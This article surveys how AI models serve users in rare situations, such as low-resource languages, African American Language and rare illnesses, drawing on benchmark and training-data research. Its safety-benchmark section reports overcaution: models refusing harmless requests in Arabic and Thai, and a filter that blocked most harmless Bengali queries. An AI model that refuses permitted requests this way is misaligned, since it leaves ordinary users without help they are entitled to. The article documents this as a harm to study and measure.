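# Evaluating AI models for users whose situations are individually rare but together common

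## How rare situations add up to a large share of users

Developers and outside testers judge AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude mainly by average scores on large sets of test questions, which lean towards common subjects and widely written languages. Many users fall outside these categories. One writes in Tagalog, while another has a disease that most doctors never see, or a dispute with a landlord that depends on a local by-law.

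The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare among users, or in the data, but together make up a large share. The term comes from statistics and from retail, where products that each sell a few copies can together sell about as many as the bestsellers. A tail user is someone whose language, body, health or circumstances fall in the long tail for the request they are making. A man with a rare muscle disease is therefore a tail user when he asks about his medication, but not when he asks for a pasta recipe.

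### The arithmetic of many small groups

If 100 traits each occur in 1% of people, and having one makes no other more or less likely, then about 63% of people have at least one. The chance that a person lacks a given trait is 0.99, so the chance of lacking all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. About 37% of people have exactly one trait, and 26% have two or more.

Real traits are not independent, so the total depends on how they overlap. It would be 1% if the same 1% of people had all 100 traits, and 100% if nobody had more than one.

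US disability figures show how much overlap between groups can matter. The *Disability Impacts All of Us Infographic*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the share of adults with each of six types of disability. Serious trouble with memory or concentration is the most common, at 13.9%, followed by trouble with walking or climbing stairs (12.2%), running errands alone (7.7%), hearing (6.2%), seeing (5.5%) and dressing or bathing (3.6%). These shares add up to 49.1%. If the six types were independent, about 40% of adults would have at least one. The actual share in 2022 was 28.7%, according to the CDC's *Disability and Health Data Now*.

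The difference arises because many people report several disabilities. *National Prevalence of Disability and Disability Types Among Adults in the US* (Varadaraj, Deal and colleagues, 2021) analysed responses from 418,268 people in the 2019 round of the same telephone survey and found that 26.8% of adults had some disability and 11.7% had more than one. Disability is also more common among older and poorer adults. Of disabled adults, 44.8% lived in households with incomes under $25,000, compared with 19.2% of other adults. Overlap therefore lowers the total, but it also means that testing each trait separately will miss people who have several difficulties at once. Because interviewers worked by telephone, the survey probably undercounts people with hearing loss. This is an example of undersampling, in which a group's share of a dataset is smaller than its share of the people whom a system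 serves or could serve.

So 63% is an illustration, not an estimate. It is a share of people, and the share of requests in the tail must be smaller because most requests do not depend on the unusual trait. But the list of traits is very long and need not stop at 100. It includes rare diseases, which alone affect some 300 million people, and the mental-health emergencies that OpenAI has counted in ChatGPT conversations, which involve well under 1% of users in a given week.

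### Rare among people and rare in the data

A situation can be rare among people or rare in training data, and the two are easy to confuse. A genetic disease with a few hundred known patients is rare among people, even if medical journals have described it thoroughly. Tagalog is rare in training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up only 0.010% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, because English dominates the Philippine internet. English accounts for 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

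A language can also have plenty of text but lack labelled data, meaning text that people have marked with the correct answers so that others can train and test systems on it. This is true of Persian, which makes up 0.70% of the same crawl and is among its top twenty languages.

This distinction affects what anyone can do about the problem. A developer with enough money and goodwill could commission a great deal of Tagalog text and thousands of Tagalog test questions, but it could not find ten thousand patients with a disease that only three hundred people have.

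### Why models do worse on rare facts

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on the uncommon knowledge that models fail to learn. It finds no agreed definition of a rare fact, though most studies define rarity by frequency. *RPDR* (2026), for instance, treats a question as long-tail if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold. The survey treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sorts rare knowledge by where it comes from: languages and dialects, cultures and regions, specialised fields, and time (both recent events and the little-digitised past). A fact that is rare on the general web may be basic knowledge in a specialised field such as contract law.

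The basic reason language models learn rare facts poorly is how developers train them. Developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. Each passage changes the parameters slightly, so a fact that appears once has far less effect than one that appears ten thousand times, and later passages can undo that effect. Predicting a generic continuation instead of the specific rare one can also often reduce the model's error. The survey describes a further handicap for low-resource languages, those with little digital text or labelled data. Models process text in fragments, and the usual methods for choosing fragments keep common English words whole but split words in these languages into many pieces.

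In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how accuracy on trivia questions varied with the number of training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, they deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. Human annotators, who had the background text in front of them, did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

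*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum rate of hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. After initial training, the rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. When a birthday never appears in the text, the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 others. The argument builds on an old statistical idea, that the number of things seen only once is a guide to how many have not been seen at all.

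More recent models still recall obscure facts less often than well-known ones, even when they have stored both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, then tested recall with ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro could recall only 63.3% of its stored facts from the least visited fifth of pages, against 84.6% from the most visited fifth. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. This is fairly good news for users with unusual questions, because a longer prompt or more computation may help the model recall what it has stored. However, the result covers only facts on Wikipedia, and much of what these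 users need is not there.

### Where tail users drop out

Users in rare situations can be overlooked at any of several stages of building a model, not only during pretraining, the initial training on text.

Some rare cases are lost before training begins, because developers commonly run a quality filter, a classifier that scores each web page and discards those below a threshold. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,094 questions, found in pages that such a filter had rejected, on which sources give differing accounts, for example two birth dates for Mother Teresa. The best of the 32 models tested, Kimi-K3, failed outright on only 2.4% of questions, but it gave both accounts on just 52.4%. Models were more likely to give the account that was more heavily documented. The test still doesn't cover the rarest cases, because Pan and colleagues kept a question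 only if authoritative sources elsewhere confirmed both answers.

After pretraining, developers shape how the model responds, relying heavily on preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. They use these records to train a reward model, which assigns any answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so training separates the scores where judges mostly agree and keeps them close where judges split evenly. Preference tuning then adjusts the main model towards answers with high scores. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model directly on the compared answers, without a separate reward model.

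It therefore matters who judges the answers. Suppose nine out of ten annotators prefer answer A and the tenth, for good reasons, prefers B. The reward model will score A higher, and tuning will push the main model towards A for everyone unless the request reveals what kind of user is asking. *MixDPO* (2026) offers some evidence from two preference datasets, with annotators grouped by education. Groups that had supplied fewer comparisons tended to have lower preference margins after tuning, meaning the model favoured their chosen answers less strongly. However, the model was very small, and a low margin indicates a poor fit to someone's preferences, not necessarily a bad answer.

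The choice of test items excludes more people. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and its headline result is usually an average. Its coverage is the share of real situations, weighted in a stated way, for which it has usable test cases. Badhe and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often take their questions from standardised exams and Wikipedia-style trivia, so local history and indigenous knowledge of plants hardly appear. Benchmarks can also under-test common subjects. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) sorted the documents in NFCorpus, a widely used benchmark for search systems, into 326 topic clusters and matched the test queries to them. Many clusters with lots of documents had few or no queries, and search systems performed worse on the queries that thinly tested clusters did have.

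Once a model is in use, developers also learn from its users, often through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People with a trait that 1% of users share will supply about 1% of these ratings, and less if bad answers drive them away. Their ratings may also be misleading. Badhe and colleagues note that people often consult a model about obscure matters because they cannot check the answer themselves. They can therefore easily give a thumbs-up to a fluent but false answer about a rare illness.

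### How an average hides the tail

A model that is 95% accurate for 90% of its users and 60% accurate for the other 10% has a respectable-looking overall accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. But users in the smaller group get a wrong answer 40% of the time, eight times as often as the others, and they receive nearly half of all the model's errors.

Undersampling the smaller group makes the model look even better. If only 2% of the test items come from that group's situations, the same model scores 94.3%. The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Raising the smaller group's score from 60% to 70% adds one point to the true overall figure, but so does raising everyone else's from 95% to a little over 96%, and data for everyone else are far easier to find.

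One remedy is to divide the test into slices, subsets of test cases that share a feature such as a language or a diagnosis, and score each slice separately. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues for this and proposes letting users define the slices that matter to them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) goes further and compares model rankings person by person; for most users, the overall ranking bore almost no relation to their own. Slicing works well for a few large groups but badly for rare situations. If the 10% in the example consists of 100 situations with 0.1% of users each, a test of 1,000 items sampled in proportion to use contains about one item per situation, and one answer is almost no evidence of how well a model handles that situation.

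There is therefore no settled way to measure how well a model serves all users in rare situations. One option is a pooled tail score, a single average over test cases from many rare situations. It uses more cases than a score for any one situation, but it can hide a group that the model fails entirely. Another option is the worst-group score, which is the score for the group that the model serves least well. It reveals such a failure but may be based on only a few cases.

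Tuning a model to typical users harms tail users only if they get worse answers than they would have got from the same model without the tuning, or from one tuned on a broader range of people. A widening gap between the two groups is not enough to show this. If tuning raises scores by ten points for typical users and two for tail users, the gap grows even though both groups get better answers. There are reasons to suspect harm, but they point to opposite faults. Badhe and colleagues report that preference tuning can make models hedge or refuse when a question is obscure. Kalai and colleagues stress that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess. A tail user could encounter either fault, and correcting one would make the other worse.

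## Languages with little digital text

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and only a few of them have plenty of text online. Some of the rest have very few speakers, but many are widely spoken and still have little online text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from August 2026, plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. Nearly half of all addresses are in English. The main languages of low- and middle-income countries have too few addresses for their number of speakers, even those spoken by hundreds of millions of people.

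Collections of training text are similarly skewed. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%.

### What the tests cover

Languages with little digital text also tend to have few tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 51 public benchmarks that test models in languages other than English. Many benchmarks reuse the same material, so the audit counts the 242 separate datasets inside them. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted each benchmark's languages, tasks and origins from its paper, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

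The datasets cover 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more datasets, while 36% of the languages appear in only one. The exact share is uncertain because the audit also counts 48 languages in this group, which would be 22%. When a language has only one dataset, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects the model or a flaw in the test.

The range of tasks tested is just as uneven. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories, such as mathematics, coding and safety. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests in one to three categories. For the least-resourced of all, more than half of the testing is translation or classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. A model could do well at both and still be unable to help someone write a job application.

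Benchmarks cover few or no languages from Oceania, South America and Central Asia. The audit found none from the Oceanic branch of the Austronesian family, which includes Samoan and Fijian. The Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts each appear in only one to three benchmarks. Sub-Saharan Africa is better covered than its share of web text would suggest, because African researchers have built their own tests. It also has the highest share of natively written material of any region.

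Elsewhere, 56% of the material is translated from English, 36% is native and 8% is partly adapted, counting each language in each dataset separately. Datasets that cover more languages tend to have more translated material and less content rooted in local culture, probably because translating one set of English questions into thirty languages is far cheaper than finding native authors for each.

An earlier review seems to contradict this, but it counted tests differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, examined 2,024 benchmark studies from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% used no translation. They counted each study once, whereas the newer audit counts a test translated into thirty languages thirty times. Most researchers may well write their own questions, but a speaker of a given language will usually find a translated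 test.

### How a translated test can mislead

When a machine translates an English benchmark into Icelandic, some of the questions will come out wrong. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), human raters marked only 20% of the items in one machine-translated Icelandic test as OK. They found that the tests people had written, translated or checked were clearly better.

Translation errors usually lower scores, because a model may answer the mistranslated question sensibly and still fail to match the original answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found such drops even after controlling for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as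 email and a calendar. One task concerned calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all three attempts in English and in none of its attempts in those three languages.

Translation errors can also raise scores. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when software translates a question and its answer options separately, grammatical gender can reveal the answer. If only one option agrees in gender with the question, a model can choose it from the grammar alone.

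Even a perfectly translated test keeps the content of the original, so an American exam in Swedish measures little of what a model knows about Swedish schools or courts. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked models on translated tests and on native Swedish ones, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Agreement was 0.89 where the tests drew on similar school subjects, but only 0.51 for facts specific to Sweden. At 0.51, the two tests rank roughly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

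Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared test scores with people's judgments of the models. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese users' judgments, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated equivalents. For science and mathematics tests, the correlations were 0.70 to 0.85 across languages. Translation therefore seems acceptable for arithmetic but poor for anything local. However, both studies cover languages with far more text than most.

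Translated tests and tests of regional knowledge do not necessarily measure command of the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined models' errors on one test of each kind. The models had mostly understood the questions, but they reasoned badly on the translated mathematics competition and lacked the facts for the regional knowledge test. A Khmer speaker could not learn from a high score on either whether a model writes readable Khmer.

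The last problem is contamination, which occurs when a test was in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the English questions can also score too highly on translations of them. To check for this, Uppadhyay and colleagues had a model rewrite each item nine times, then tested whether seven recent models did better on the original wording. For MGSM, a widely used set of translated primary-school mathematics problems, they found signs of contamination in 45.5% of the combinations of model and language. The figure was 1.7% for the newer Global MMLU and zero for MILU, a test of knowledge about India.

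A low figure is weaker evidence in a low-resource language, because the method depends on good paraphrases and models write worse ones in such languages. Memorisation also does more harm there, because if a language has only one dataset and models have memorised it, no usable evidence about that language is left.

### Whose votes rank the models

Rankings built on user votes avoid translation, because people write their own requests. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so the ranking depends on who visits. For *Whose Facts Count?*, a September 2026 audit, Zahra, Sk. and Chung sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection linked to the site. English accounted for 76.3% of them, compared with 25.9% of internet users, a figure they credit to the International Telecommunication Union. Chinese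 accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. In proportion to their shares of internet users, they would have appeared about 31, 29 and 26 times.

A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of English contests but in only 40% of contests in other languages. If 76.3% of votes come from English contests, A wins about 51% of the time overall and ranks higher. If only 25.9% come from English contests, A wins about 44% of the time and ranks lower. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the site's rankings reflect what English-speaking early adopters prefer, not what is best for users worldwide.

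The comparison is rough because many people whose first language is Hindi choose to write to models in English, perhaps because they get better answers that way. The shortage of Hindi conversations therefore overstates the shortage of Hindi speakers. The sample also covers one public release of past conversations rather than the votes behind today's rankings. But whatever the reason for the shortage, a handful of Hindi conversations is too few to show which model writes the best Hindi.

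### How current models perform

Models have made their clearest progress on translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The gap between a model's results in English and in other languages can be a misleading measure of this progress, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong in every language has almost no gap. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 models each question ten times per language and estimated how much of each model's success in English carries over to other languages. If a model answers a question correctly in English with probability *s*, its expected success rate in another language is *m* × *s*, where *m* is the model's score. A score of 1 means the model is expected to do as well in the other language as in English.

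Newer models had a median score of 0.97 on a corrected version of MGSM, up from 0.90 for older models, and 0.93 on a knowledge test in 29 languages, up from 0.75. Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may be memorisation. MGSM is among the tests with the strongest signs of it.

They found no such progress on ECLeKTic, which uses facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and tests models on them in eleven others. Models still often fail to use in one language what they have learned in another, especially when the two use different scripts. Web search makes this less serious in practice, but it matters for anyone asking about a place or custom documented only in a neighbouring language.

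The EU offers a good test of smaller languages because it has 24 official languages, including Irish and Maltese. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in these languages and six others on 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words. Software translated the instructions, but each game's rules determine success, so a bad translation could corrupt few answers. A model's score, out of 100, is the share of games it completes without breaking the rules, multiplied by how well it plays those games.

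| Model | English | German | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 70.1 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 63.0 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 57.9 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 42.5 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
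| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 16.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The two commercial models, at the top of the table, beat all seven open-weight models in every official EU language. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, which makes them attractive to public bodies and small local developers. Their scores are higher in languages with more web text, but the commercial models' scores show no such link. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, and native speakers checked the translated instructions in just six of the 30 languages, so small differences mean little, but the drop in Irish is too large and consistent to dismiss.

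Agents still do worse in other major languages than in English. Caciolai and colleagues at Meta tested seven agents in ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish. With three attempts at each task, the agents solved between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points fewer tasks than in English. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%. It handled numbers about as well as in English, but it more often took the wrong number of actions or wrote a poor final reply. The researchers attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to faulty grading, so comparing raw scores would considerably overstate how much of the gap is due to the model.

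Across four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. This is partly the effect that Bajpai and colleagues warn about, since English scores rose too. The average for the other languages rose from about 55% of the English score to about 60%, a slight improvement but still far from parity.

African languages are further behind, although the broadest results are for models from 2024 and 2025. Azime and colleagues compiled scores on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. In the African languages, it did almost as well as in English at recognising what a user wants (84.4 against 87.8) but much worse at mathematics (59.9 against 82.4). Gemma 3, an open-weight model, averaged 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African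 languages.

Newer models do better on at least one narrow skill. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests whether models can work out the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. Given one worked example, GPT-4o correctly identified which word governs another in 46.1% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 56.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69.7%. Gemini's results ranged from 56.3% in Xhosa to 83.4% in Swahili, so an average across African languages obscures much of what a speaker of any one of them would experience.

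Evidence on most other languages is limited. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) tracks models in up to 200 languages, but it fills gaps with machine-translated questions and samples only ten items for each model, task and language, so one answer moves a score by ten points. Its overall score for a model is an average across languages, and weighting them by number of speakers would give a different score.

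Price is another remaining gap. Providers usually charge by the token, or fragment of text, so users pay more in languages whose words models split into many pieces. In the EU study, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. For Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much and achieved 58% of its English score. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares tokenizers, the systems that split text into tokens. Amharic needs about 7.4 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's o200k but about 2.5 times as many with Gemma 4's tokenizer, which suggests that developers could reduce much of this extra cost.

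### Safety tests in few languages

Safety benchmarks check whether a model produces harmful content, or whether a filter recognises it. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 of them, only seven of which focus on low-resource languages. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. Eighteen of the 27 do not account for dialect or for mixing languages in one sentence, as many people in Singapore and India do every day. One reviewer did most of the scoring, and a second agreed only moderately, so the finer ratings are less reliable than these broad counts.

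Other reviews have found the same shortage. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and all other languages was growing, and that even other large languages received little attention. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 combinations of dataset and language that tested safety, almost all in better-resourced languages. Of the 23 model releases they examined from 2024 to 2026, only four reported safety tests in more than one language.

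Translated safety tests have the faults of other translated tests, and they also cover only the harms listed in the original. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark, IndoSafety, which has seven categories of harm missing from standard Western lists, including misrepresentation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. For another benchmark, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 moral scenarios, some about good manners during power cuts, a topic unlikely to appear in a test translated from English.

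Blocking or refusing harmless requests also harms users, and only five of the 27 benchmarks measure this systematically. One of them tested a type of filter that blocks text a model rates as statistically unusual, and the filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. Another found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but refused more harmless requests. A test that counted only harmful answers would have rated Claude better in Arabic and Thai and missed the extra refusals, which many ordinary users of those languages would notice first.

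### Are more datasets enough?

The World Bank recommends more text in underrepresented languages and support for local AI development. The EU results partly support the call for more text, since open-weight models do better in languages with more web text. But GPT-5.4 does as well in Maltese as in English despite the tiny amount of Maltese online. Parity is therefore possible, but Hakimov and colleagues conclude that public web pages alone will not achieve it, and they suggest sources such as public broadcasters' archives.

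Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, objects that this treats a question of control as one of quantity. Olofsson points out that a model that can translate a Yoruba sentence may still be unable to give reliable health advice in Yoruba, so someone has to decide which of these counts as working. Olofsson wants speakers to decide this, and to decide how others collect and use their language data. The proposal follows the example of Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers that holds that communities should own the data that represent them.

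The claim that speakers should help define the tests is well supported. Local tests match local users' judgments better, and native authors think of harms that translators miss. But a few speakers can misrepresent a language nearly as badly as a translation can. About two-thirds of the contributors to one Arabic safety benchmark came from Egypt. In SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, Zahra and colleagues traced 117 of the 4,326 questions to one contributor who repeatedly asked when Colombian towns were founded.

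The claim that speakers should control the data rests more on fairness than on measured results. Olofsson cites evidence that models serve many languages badly, but does not cite any comparison of models built with and without community control. The argument can still hold, since people may have a right to a say even if scores stay the same, but a government with a limited budget cannot yet tell how much community control would improve a service.

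Budgets matter because native work is slow. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Some languages therefore have to come first, and the choice tends to depend on which tests already exist. When Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by their readiness for safety benchmarks, they put every language outside FLORES-200, an existing translation test, into the lowest group, except Nigerian Pidgin. That left 58 candidates out of more than 2,000 languages. The lowest group is meant to attract basic support, but under this rule a language generally has to be in the translation test before it can be considered for a safety benchmark.

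## African American Language and other minority dialects

African American Language (AAL) is the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Researchers also call it African American English or African American Vernacular English. It has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Researchers compare it with mainstream English, the variety that schools teach and most publishers use.

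African American Language (AAL) is much rarer in preference data than in the US population. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) cites figures that Black Americans make up 13.6% of the US population and that 80–90% of them speak AAL, which comes to about 11–12% of Americans. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li et al., 2026) reports that software for detecting AAL and other dialects found dialect features in only 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts in two open preference datasets.

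Comparing dialects gives a cleaner test than comparing languages because it avoids the errors and foreign subject matter of translated tests. A researcher can write the same question in two English dialects, with the same facts and correct answer, and give both versions to a model. Any reliable difference in accuracy must then come from the wording. The comparison works only if both versions are equally clear and the African American Language version is something a speaker would actually write.

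### Making two versions of one question

The cheapest way to build a dialect test is to convert mainstream text with grammar rules. A program called Multi-VALUE takes its rules from a linguistic database and can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used it to convert three tests into six dialects. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google users, three fairly small models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower in African American Language (AAL). On science exam questions, they lost at most one point.

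Pan, Choi and colleagues also report much larger losses, around 20 points in the worst cases, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in mainstream English. This method can only find losses, because it leaves out questions that the model got wrong in mainstream English and right in the dialect. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Gemma-2B scored 34.1% in mainstream English and 34.2% in AAL, yet by this method it lost 15.6 points. A model that is mostly guessing will change many of its answers whenever the wording changes.

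They also found that a few dialect rules cause much of the performance loss, especially using "it's" for "there is", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". On questions where one of these three rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss.

Rule-based conversion changes grammar but not phrasing, so it can produce text that nobody would write. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of another converter, which changes spelling to reflect pronunciation, at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. A model may therefore do badly on converted text because the text is unnatural, not because it is AAL.

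Paying AAL speakers to rewrite the questions avoids this problem. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers to write the AAL versions for ReDial, a set of 1,216 question pairs in coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Some of the speakers had a computing background and worked on the coding questions. Other speakers checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAL checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. Models' scores fell more on these rewrites than on rule-converted versions of the same questions, even when the rules added as many AAL features as possible. One reason is that speakers also changed the phrasing. Where a mainstream question used "encode the answer", a speaker might write "wrap it up", which no grammar rule would produce.

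Human rewriting has its own faults. Only one person rewrote each question and one other checked it, so a writer's personal habits can be mistaken for features of the dialect. A rewrite may also be less clear than the original, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to AAL. The rewrites are also somewhat artificial, since few people would phrase a logic puzzle this way unless they were paid to.

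Some researchers therefore start from real AAL, usually posts on Twitter, and have people or software write the mainstream version. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses transcribed interviews instead. This material is the most natural, but a tweet has no correct answer, so researchers can use it to study how a model responds to AAL, not how accurately the model answers questions.

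### How large the gap is

In late 2024, Lin and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested scored lower in African American Language than in mainstream English. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mostly because its score on planning questions dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. When they told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. The reasoning model o1 had a gap of 2.6 points. Telling models to rephrase the question in mainstream English first did not close the gap, and it made the answers longer and so more expensive.

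In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in August 2026. Yang first removed duplicates from ReDial, repaired faulty questions, and made every question multiple-choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with step-by-step reasoning, followed by the gap with and without that reasoning.

| Model | Mainstream English | AAL | Gap with reasoning | Gap without reasoning |
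|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

GPT-5.5 gets 8.9% of the mainstream questions wrong and 12.0% of the AAL ones, a gap of about three points, so an AAL speaker would see about a third more errors. The smallest gaps in the table could be chance, but all 16 show more errors on the AAL questions. Reasoning narrowed the gap for four models and widened it for the other four. GPT-5.5's gap is no smaller than o1's was in 2024, although Yang's changes to the questions make that comparison rough.

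Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to be the main cause of the lower scores on AAL questions. In a further test on smaller models, Yang corrupted the mainstream questions, for instance by deleting 15% of the characters at random. None of these changes lowered scores by more than 1.23 points, while AAL lowered them by 3.09. Either the models misread AAL grammar and phrasing, or some of the rewrites are less clear than the originals. Every model answered the same rewrites, so an unclear one would lower all their scores, and agreement among the models doesn't show which explanation is right.

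### Tracing the gap through training

Yang looked for the source of the gap at each stage of building a model, beginning with the tokenizer, which may store "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. In pairs of tweets, the AAL version used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word. This difference is far smaller than the one for Amharic and can hardly explain the errors. Singaporean English uses fewer tokens than mainstream English, yet Pan, Choi and colleagues generally found the largest losses in that dialect.

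In a second test, Yang made nine models read the questions one character at a time instead of in the usual tokens, so that neither dialect was split into more awkward fragments than the other. If the splitting caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This rules out the splitting of a user's question as the main cause, though splitting could still have had an effect during training, when these models learned English from ordinary tokens. According to the paper's introduction, the test reduced a different gap, in how uncertain the models were while reading, but the detailed results show no consistent reduction.

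Yang then examined gradients, the changes that training on a piece of text would make to a model's parameters. If a model learned mainly from meaning, two versions of one question should change it in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the AAL and mainstream versions of a question scored 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream questions. A mainstream question and a copy with 15% of its characters deleted scored 0.36, so by this measure the AAL version differed from the mainstream one about as much as badly damaged text did.

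This result is less surprising given that a model learns in pretraining to predict the exact next word, and the versions differ in their exact words. Still, it suggests that much of what a model learns from mainstream text may not carry over to AAL. Yang trained no models, so the study cannot show when in training the gap appears or what would prevent it.

### What reward models favour

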